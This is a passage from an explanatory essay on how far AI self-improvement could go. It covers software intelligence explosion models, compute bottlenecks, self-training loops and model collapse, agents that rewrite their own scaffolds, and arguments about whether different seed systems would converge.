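| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They recommend rounding these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to extra computing power, making three years of overall progress on software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

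The chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial speed-up is also about 60%, but this follows from the range chosen for r. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1, where progress accelerates. The simulation consistently combines the judgements used as its inputs, but it can't make them more reliable.

Two variants gave similar results for three years of progress. In one, the company has to train each new system from scratch, so it uses some of its software gains to shorten the training runs, and the probabilities hardly change. In the other, AI takes over research gradually. This starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and r is higher, so the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

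All these results are about how much progress happens in a given period. The range of possible ceilings is an input, so the results don't include a probability for where the process ends. A run that makes only two years' worth of progress in its first year might still reach a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away much later.

### Would experiments hold progress back?

AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. For reasons like these, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress. Davidson examines Epoch's version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

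That version relies on a formula economists use for production with two inputs:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is cognitive labour and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). For α = 1/2 and ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 2^5, or about 30 times today's pace. For ρ = −0.4, which is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch cites, it is about 6 times. Davidson and Houlden's simulation in effect sets ρ to zero, which removes the maximum.

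Davidson gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubles, so applying their estimates to a thousandfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. Their data also reflect increases in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. He thinks an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could surely manage more than 6 times today's pace by choosing better experiments, running them at smaller scales and stopping the unpromising ones early.

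He also argues that progress is limited by the number of experiments, which software can increase. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test it twice as often. A sceptic could answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs are informative, and that the number of those would stay fixed. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though such experiments became rarer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

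Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing power. They found that it readily can when they used total research computing power. When they measured computing power relative to the size of the largest models, the two were strong complements, which would prevent a software-only explosion. The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which cannot be determined from four companies' data.

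Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect until cognitive labour is about 100,000 times what humans contribute. He gives a 10–40% chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year despite the bottleneck.

### Limits on pace and limits on level

Even if the sceptics are right about experiments, a limit on the pace of progress doesn't limit how far software can eventually improve. Suppose labour is unlimited and the fixed supply of computing power initially allows progress at 30 times the recent pace. Ideas still get harder to find, so with Davidson and Houlden's median β of 0.25, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before. Software then improves roughly as the fourth power of time. Progress keeps slowing but has no upper limit, and a rise of 10 OOMs takes about 13 years. If the initial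 pace is only 6 times the recent one, the same rise takes nearly 70 years.

A company could lose interest long before then, and progress would stall in practice. But if the bottleneck is the only obstacle, progress can resume when someone buys more chips. If software has already reached the best that fixed hardware allows, more researchers and time won't improve it further.

The time needed to train new models also limits the pace of improvement. The longest runs take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Companies could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, though nobody knows how much improvement that would yield. Slow training runs delay each improvement but don't lower the level that software eventually reaches.

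### Is the range of ceilings wide enough?

Commenters on Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that nothing in it rules out much larger gains. They asked, for example, why a better learning algorithm should bring at most a 30-fold gain when known physical limits would permit far more. Davidson agreed that the estimate for learning algorithms is especially poorly grounded. The category began as a catch-all for improvements nobody had listed, and he got the numbers by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He also accepted that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation's range.

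Davidson still thinks the range is informative. The estimated gap between AI training and human learning is based on at least some numbers, and 10 OOMs is large compared with the gains that researchers have measured. Epoch found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and found no gains that were much larger. However, this measures how little computation people need to reproduce an old system, while the estimated ceiling concerns how good a system they can build with a fixed amount of computation. Davidson conceded that this difference weakens the comparison.

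In response to one commenter, he reran the simulation with the highest possible ceiling raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning, a millionfold increase. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, and the chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points. Mistakes about the ceiling therefore have fairly little effect on the forecast of the first year, but they change any forecast of the endpoint by their full size.

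The model also leaves out new paradigms and assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. A new kind of AI might get much more from the same computation, or the current kind might stop improving soon after it automates research. Davidson and Houlden say they probably underestimate the chances of both very large and very small explosions for this reason. In their model, thirty years of progress in one year would need either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major change of paradigm, and they think a change of paradigm is more likely.

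### Revisions in 2026

Research in 2026 has revised estimates of the feedback in these models more than the distance to the ceiling. Chan and colleagues, using work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They say that if r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, but they do not estimate when r would fall.

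The same work gives a reason for doubt, because past progress came partly from computing power for research, which grew alongside the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that allowing for this cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction for fixed computing power, from 4 to 3. Progress would accelerate under the smaller correction but fade from the start under the larger one, so Ho and Whitfill propose that companies test this directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the returns to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

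Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to several fields where discoveries in one help progress in the others. Chips can then improve along with software, so the ceiling for fixed hardware no longer applies. They derive a condition for growth faster than exponential and show that automation can offset diminishing returns, but such a condition doesn't determine the level at which growth stops.

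*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions whether better AI researchers can be treated as equivalent to more of them. If they always could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The distinction also affects the ceiling on software improvement, because a system that needs a million times less computing power may still be unable to do some of the tasks.

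A lack of data could keep those tasks out of reach. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, so their 6 to 16 OOMs include gains from better training material, and their model assumes that AI systems can supply it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, models can generate attempts and learn from automatic checks of whether they succeeded, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

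## Where do systems trained on their own output stop improving?

A company that runs short of human-written text can train a language model on the model's own output. Researchers have often tried this with small models, and the gains usually stop within a few rounds. It is therefore the only kind of self-improvement where people can check their predictions of where it ends.

The usual loop has three steps:

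1. A model writes several answers to each question in a large set.
2. A verifier, often the same model with different instructions, judges the answers and throws out the ones it considers poor.
3. The model trains on the remaining answers, and the loop starts again.

A model trained on its own output can improve without being given the correct answers, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who couldn't find the factors of 8,633 can still check that 89 × 97 equals 8,633.

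### Measuring the gap between solving and judging

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage with the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model writes 128 answers to a question, the number used in the paper, and 64 are correct. If the verifier keeps 80 answers, of which 48 are correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and the gap is 10 percentage points. The paper also calculates a relative gap, which divides the gap by the original error rate. In this example, the relative gap is 10/50, or 20%.

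They measure the gap before any training because simply comparing accuracy before and after training would make better formatting look like better reasoning. In two of their models, accuracy rose by more than the gap after the first round of training, because the models had also learned to write answers in the format the test required.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap nearly closed within two or three rounds for four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It closed about as fast for the largest model as for the smallest.

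Where a loop stops improving depends on the task as well as the model, and some tasks have no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers added less than 1 point. A model that never learned a fact can't recognise it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a sudoku reliably.

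The loop also makes a model's answers less varied. After several rounds, the models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer across many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier fails to recognise rare correct answers, so training removes them. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

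### Predicting where the loop stops

If the gap drives improvement, and improvement closes the gap, it should be possible to calculate where the process ends. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, do this with a pair of growth equations. They measure capability by uncertainty, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to its own answer. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average for answers the model gives straight away. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the average for answers it selects from 16 candidates, after discarding those it scores badly. The equations are

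dU_s/dt = −α·E

dU_v/dt = −β·E

E = k·G − b, with G = U_s − U_v

Here t counts passes through the training questions, which are the rounds of this loop, and G is the gap. E is the force that the gap exerts on both abilities, α and β set how strongly each responds, and k and b relate the force to the gap. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier. This is plausible, since the solver trains directly on the verifier's selections. The gap then shrinks exponentially:

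G(t) = (G₀ − b/k)·e^(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

where G₀ is the initial gap. Improvement stops when G reaches b/k, because E is then zero. The solver's final uncertainty is

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − (G₀ − b/k)·α/(α − β)

As an example, let α = 2, β = 1, k = 0.25 and b = 2.5, and let the solver start at 100 and the verifier at 60, in arbitrary units:

| Round | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
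|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 48.2 | 28.2 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 41.0 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| Limit | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The limit can be estimated from the first three solver readings alone. The solver's uncertainty fell by 23.6 in the first two rounds and 14.3 in the next two, a ratio of about 0.61. If later falls keep shrinking by the same ratio, the total fall will be 60, taking the uncertainty from 100 to 40. This is an advantage over the growth equations for AI progress in general, in which the modeller has to supply the ceiling. But a small error in one reading can change the estimate considerably. If the reading at round 4 had been 64 instead of 62.1, the predicted limit would have been about 50.

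Sun and colleagues recommend estimating the constants from the first few rounds in this way, but their published test fits the curve to all ten rounds. The curve accounts for over 90% of the variation, which supports the exponential shape. It doesn't show that a curve fitted to the first three rounds would have predicted the tenth correctly, and they report no comparison of predicted and observed limits.

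They do report where the accuracy of two models ended up. The last column shows what happened when they replaced some of the models' own selections with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy at start | After self-training | With outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Math (competition problems) | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
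| Llama-3.2-3B | Math | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

These are scores on the questions used for training, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. Outside answers helped most on the Math questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, well ahead of both models. Its answers made little difference on GSM8K, where its 91% was only slightly above the two models' final scores without outside answers. It also mattered little whether the outside answers were added in the first round, in the eighth or evenly throughout.

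A more serious weakness is that the prediction concerns uncertainty, not accuracy. The two usually improve together, but in some runs on the Math questions, Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini both became more confident and less accurate after several rounds of training. Sun and colleagues think the verifier had selected wrong answers to which the models assigned high probability. The equations would predict how confident such a model eventually becomes, but not whether its answers are right.

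The formula also implies that a weaker starting model can finish ahead. If the solver in the example starts at 110 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the wider gap drives more improvement, and the solver ends at 30 instead of 40. That is hard to believe. The example holds the constants fixed, but they probably differ between models. In one comparison, α was 146 for a model fresh from general training and 16 for a version trained further on maths. A forecast therefore applies only to the model and task whose early rounds were used to estimate the constants.

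### Model collapse

Without a verifier, self-training can make a model worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits. The researchers called this degeneration "model collapse".

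The main cause is that each generation trains on only a sample of what the last one could produce. If a phrase appears on average once in 10,000 sentences and the next model trains on 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. Later generations then can't recover it from that model's output.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) calculates the loss of diversity exactly for a simple case, in which each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the last. Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ. Each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, so with 1,000 outputs per generation, half of it is gone after about 693 generations.

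Collapse occurred in experiments that replaced most or all of the old data in each generation. No AI company has to do that, though collapse looked like a serious threat to them because the internet was filling up with machine-written text. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues published experiments in which they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the generations add errors in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models.

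Later work has shown that the share of real data can shrink towards zero without causing collapse. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that moves part of the way back towards the real data in each generation. If the real data's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original error remains after nine generations and a hundredth after 99. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. As with shrinking gains in capability, the outcome depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit. This assumes very large samples. Finite samples also have to grow fast enough to outweigh the noise. Other studies they review found that correcting or editing the synthetic text can also prevent collapse.

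Model collapse is therefore a risk of one careless procedure, not a general limit on self-training. But preventing collapse only keeps a model from drifting away from the real data, and doesn't make the model better than that data.

### Why improvement needs correction from outside

Zenil and colleagues argue that a model that only imitates its predecessor has no reason to improve at all. Let Q be the predecessor, seen as a set of probabilities for every possible output, and let R be the successor. The standard training objective is to minimise

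H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the predecessor's output is, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the predecessor, and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so every model is a fixed point of perfect imitation. Imperfect imitation produces changes, but nothing makes them improvements unless the loop has some standard of what counts as better.

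The paper describes its main thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", although its subtitle says the Singularity is not near. It accepts that a loop can improve when something independent of the model judges the results. Self-play in chess is the clearest example. The program generates all its own games, but the rules determine who wins, regardless of how the program evaluated its position. Proof checkers provide the same independent check in mathematics, as do measurements of running time when the goal is a faster program.

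In the loops that Song and Sun studied, the model judges its own output. This can still help, because a model may contain information that it doesn't ordinarily use. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in which a single marked entry gives the answer. If the list has 1,024 entries, the complete list provides 10 bits of information about where the mark is, but someone who reads only half of it gets 5.5 bits on average. More computation can extract more information from the list, but never more than 10 bits. A model that checks its own answers is similarly limited to the information it already contains, which would explain why it improves for a few rounds and then stops.

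In 2024 Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind approached the same question from the other side, by asking what a closed system would need in order to master any skill that people wanted it to have. He gave three conditions:

- The feedback it receives must be informative enough, and must stay aligned with what people want.
- Its experience must cover a broad enough range of situations.
- It must have enough capacity and computing power.

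Schaul assumes that the third condition will eventually be met and concentrates on the other two. He proposes having language models play a large and growing number of "language games", each with its own rules and scoring.

He is more hopeful than Zenil and colleagues, but they agree that feedback is the central issue. They disagree about whether a system can keep producing good feedback for itself as its goals get broader. In a game, the score is right by definition. A system that investigates an unfamiliar disease has to decide what to measure and which results to trust, so it would have to keep improving its own tests. Nobody has yet shown that a closed system can do this indefinitely, and I don't expect the evidence from chess to settle the question.

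### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system can also improve without training its model, by rewriting its scaffold, which is the set of tools and instructions that organise the model's work. A coding agent can edit the scaffold because it is ordinary code.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, usually a high-scoring one with few descendants, and has it study its own failures and rewrite its code. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents in the archive lets the system return to designs that looked unpromising at first. The line that led to the best agent on one test included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

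In 80 iterations, the system invented more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley–Gödel Machine picks which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform. The Mendel Gödel Machine, introduced by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also lets an agent compare several of its own attempts, or learn from how an agent in another line tackled the same task. The results below come from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

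| System | Model taking the test | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |

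The Darwin results are hard to compare with the others because the models and the selections of tasks differ. The Huxley system alone has scored both 56.7% and 73.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks with different models (*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, 2026; Liu and colleagues). Huxley and Mendel can be compared more fairly, since both started from the same agent and had the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites, but their SWE-bench results differ by only three tasks out of 60.

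None of these final scores has been shown to be an endpoint. The Darwin run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have produced further gains. The gains did taper off quickly in a version where the agent doing the rewriting never changed. The Mendel and Huxley runs ended when the budget ran out, although a system at 93% on Polyglot has little left to gain on that test. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the agents approach a perfect design, but these assume the perfect design from the start.

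The plateau is clearer on questions that need reasoning more than tools. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which levelled off at about 76% on difficult maths and science questions, where its scaffold gave no gain over the bare model. Better editing tools can help a model find a fault in a large program, but they are not much use for a problem it has to solve by reasoning alone.

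Changing the model can move the limit. When the Darwin system's best scaffold ran with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 50%, with no further rewriting of the scaffold. The first, simple agent solved only 19% with the same model. Improvements to the model and to the scaffold evidently depend on each other.

### The frozen-weight ceiling

In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, turned the idea that an unchanged model limits its scaffold into a formal proposition. Call the model's weights (its trained numbers) W, and measure the quality of its work on a scale from 0 to 1. They make two assumptions:

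1. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes that the agent is able to make, even though W stays fixed.
2. There is a maximum quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will ever exceed.

The system then levels off at or below V*(W), and it can pass that level only if someone changes the model. The proof consists of adding up the gains. If quality starts at 0.6 and the maximum is 0.9, future gains can total at most 0.3, so at most 30 rounds can each add 0.01 or more.

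The first assumption means that progress need not slow steadily on the way to the ceiling. For example, an agent might write a script to test each part of a program separately, and then succeed with repairs it previously couldn't check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

The proposition is weak as a prediction of an endpoint because its second assumption already includes a ceiling, and the argument doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. It could be very high. A scaffold is a program, so a model with frozen weights could write one that trains a successor to do the work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reasonably treat retraining as a separate case that can raise the ceiling, but this means the proposition doesn't cover what most people mean by recursive self-improvement.

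Their evidence is also inconclusive, as they acknowledge. When Claude models had four rounds to fix 55 real software bugs, the gain from each round shrank towards zero. In 401 development sessions that used AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one revision to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools show the same pattern, so the cause may be the nature of programming tasks. They propose a better test but have not run it. Researchers would hold the model fixed, add one capability to the scaffold at a time, and record both the gains per round and the number of tasks the agent can ever solve.

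Adding more agents doesn't help much either. Picking the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best agent's ceiling. A majority vote can exceed that ceiling, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In a pool of 30 agents that all used Claude models, most agents failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks. A vote among a million copies of one model might be no better at correcting the mistakes they share.

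### From narrow loops to research

An AI system that did research could run experiments, collect new data, train successors from scratch and help design better chips. Each of these would remove a condition that limited the narrow loops. Song's models stopped improving once they had learned all they could from their own judgement, but experiments can provide information that self-checking can't. The self-rewriting agents had to keep the same model, while a research system could train a new one. A small model's final score on competition maths is therefore of almost no use in predicting where an automated laboratory would stop improving.

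Improvement could continue across a series of models even if each one levels off. Song and colleagues found that, with suitable methods of checking, the relative gap grows with the amount of computation used to train the original model. A laboratory whose model had stopped improving could train a larger one and start again with a wider gap. However, the researchers measured this on maths problems, using models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it is a guess that the pattern continues much further.

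The dependence on good checks is the part of these results most likely to carry over. AI systems can already propose designs and hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them, and Zenil and colleagues expect deciding which ones are right to become the bottleneck. A reliable but slow check, such as a drug trial, mainly limits how fast systems improve. The final level they reach is at risk when the only available judge shares the proposer's mistakes. For example, a system might have to choose between research programmes whose value will take decades to establish, using only its own opinion. It could then end up like the Phi models that became more confident as they became less accurate. If so, self-improvement might go very far in mathematics and chip design, where a proof checker or a measurement can show whether a result is right, and level off much earlier in fields that depend on judgement.

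## Would different starting systems end up alike?

Suppose that two laboratories begin self-improvement with quite different seed systems, and that both processes run until they stop. If they were bound to produce the same program, a forecaster could describe the endpoint without knowing anything about the seed. Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 that this would happen. He argued that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence would converge on one software architecture, "a practically computable agent similar to AIXI". (AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run.) His main argument has four steps:

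1. Intelligence has a maximum.
2. Every self-improving system eventually reaches it, whatever route it takes.
3. Each system then shortens its own code in order to run faster.
4. Only one shortest program has maximum intelligence, so all the systems end up as that program.

Yampolskiy calls this claim a theorem in the heading but a theory and an intuition in the text. "Intuition" is the most accurate of the three, because he offers no proof. He also suggests that a sufficiently intelligent system could take a shortcut by working out the final design from basic physics and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity.

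He concedes that the systems could fail to converge if intelligence has no maximum, if several equally short programs reach it, or if the systems lack general intelligence and suit different environments.

### Is there one shortest, most intelligent program?

On Legg and Hutter's scale, computable agents can approach the top score but never reach it, so there is no best program for a system to shorten. One could instead look for the shortest program that scores within 1% of the top, or within 0.1%, but the two might be quite different.

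A fixed computer has a best program because it can run only finitely many, but which program is best depends on the computer. Storing answers tends to work better on a machine with plenty of memory and a slow processor, while recomputing them tends to work better on one with little memory and a fast processor.

The weakest step is the claim that a system would shorten its code to gain speed, because short programs are often slow. A program of a few pages could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would not choose its first move before the Sun burned out. Chess players instead use tables of solved endgames. Those covering positions with up to seven pieces take up about 18 terabytes and give an answer almost at once. Compilers also make programs longer to speed them up, by writing out the steps of a loop one after another.

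A self-improving system would have some reason to keep its code short, since short code needs less memory and is easier to check. It would probably settle on a compromise between length and speed that depends on what memory and processor time cost.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any sound set of axioms can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest that produce their output. So even two systems that judged programs only by length might stop at different ones, with neither able to prove that no shorter program would work.

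Ties between equally short programs are also likely. If two instructions don't affect each other, swapping them gives a new program with the same length and behaviour, so a program with 20 such pairs has about a million versions. Yampolskiy could reasonably count all of these as one architecture. But his argument doesn't rule out ties between programs that work on different principles, and those would be harder to count as one.

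The shortest program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most the length of a translator to a program's minimum length, but a one-bit difference can change which of two programs is shorter.

### How AIXI depends on its starting assumptions

AIXI's reference machine determines which environments it considers plausible before it has any experience. The choice of machine matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it also has to act.

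Their proof uses a prior they call dogmatic. They start with any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, however foolish. They then define an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but never rewards it again once it disobeys. Finally, they choose a reference machine that makes this environment 100 times as plausible as the usual mixture of environments.

With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because it earns nothing in the environment that AIXI considers almost certain. AIXI will therefore obey whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that the threat is empty, because obeying leads to the same observations whether or not the threat is real, so the odds stay at 100 to 1.

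If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the rule gets only every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

So an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when measured by another. Any computable rule, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. The choice of machine can therefore matter far more than Legg and Hutter expected, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

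Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule out perverse ones like this, although Leike and Hutter agree that it is an unnatural choice. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine leaves the problem of choosing the standard. A perverse machine can also look ordinary by such tests. The one in the example above needs at most 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine.

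More exploration can reduce an agent's dependence on its starting assumptions. If every mistake is recoverable, and the agent knows this and cares enough about the distant future, it ends up acting optimally whatever those assumptions were. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a partial remedy for AIXI. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how plausible it is, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent may have to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and some environments contain traps that it can never leave.

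Making AIXI computable doesn't solve the problem either. AIXItl is a computable version that limits program length and running time, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops it from taking any action.

"Similar to AIXI" therefore describes a large family of agents, some of which behave completely differently. Two self-improving systems would become the same agent only if they started with the same assumptions or shared enough experience to override their different ones. This is a bigger problem for Yampolskiy than his lack of a proof, because even a proof that every system becomes a version of AIXI would not establish which version.

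### Why the route could matter

Self-improving systems may also stop in different places because they started in different places. Imagine nine possible designs in a row, each a small change from its neighbours, with these levels of capability:

3, 5, 6, 4, 2, 5, 8, 9, 7

One simple process always moves to the better neighbour and stops when neither is an improvement. If it starts from the 3 at the left-hand end, it moves to 5 and then stops at 6. If it starts from the 2 in the middle, it moves right to 5, then 8, then 9. The weaker seed system finishes higher because the stronger one would have to get worse before it could improve further. Yampolskiy himself notes that a system may be unable to avoid temporary losses of intelligence if the space of designs contains local peaks. Real searches run into such dips, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

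More capable systems might escape these traps by searching further from their current design. In the row of nine, a process that could test designs four steps away would jump from 6 to 8. Chalmers made a similar point about designers who leap to distant regions, and this is the best reason to expect the seed's influence to fade. However, the leap works only if the system can recognise that the distant design is better, perhaps before anyone has spent years refining it.

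Early choices of architecture can be hard to reverse for the same reason. A design that runs well on existing chips attracts more research, and manufacturers then build new chips to suit it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this advantage the "hardware lottery". A rival design might be better in the long run but look worse in every early test, because it would lack the chips and the years of refinement.

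Yampolskiy asks whether some of the seed system's code, such as its goals or the module that checks its successors, would have to pass unaltered from one generation to the next, like stretches of DNA that many species share. If the checking module stayed the same, the seed's standard for improvement would apply to every later generation. He also worries that harmless-looking bugs might build up over the generations, as mutations do. Two copies of one seed could then diverge, since they would be unlikely to pick up the same bugs.

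Different starting systems could also end up at different levels of capability, as well as with different designs. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a limit inherited from the seed system as one possible ceiling. If a process stalls there, Yampolskiy's argument fails at its second step, because the system never reaches the maximum that was supposed to make it like the others.

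### Do today's models grow more alike?

Nobody can yet compare the endpoints of two self-improvement processes. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary neural networks, which turn each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that these representations become more alike as models improve, and are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality.

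"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each item, it found the other items with the closest representations in each model, then measured how many of these neighbours the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

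Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The last two reasons resemble Yampolskiy's argument, which relies on there being a single best program and on a preference for short code.

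But the measured similarity was modest. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours in a set of about a thousand items. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

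Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note that larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers and have more layers to compare. Both can raise similarity scores, even between unrelated models. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

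The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The models became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

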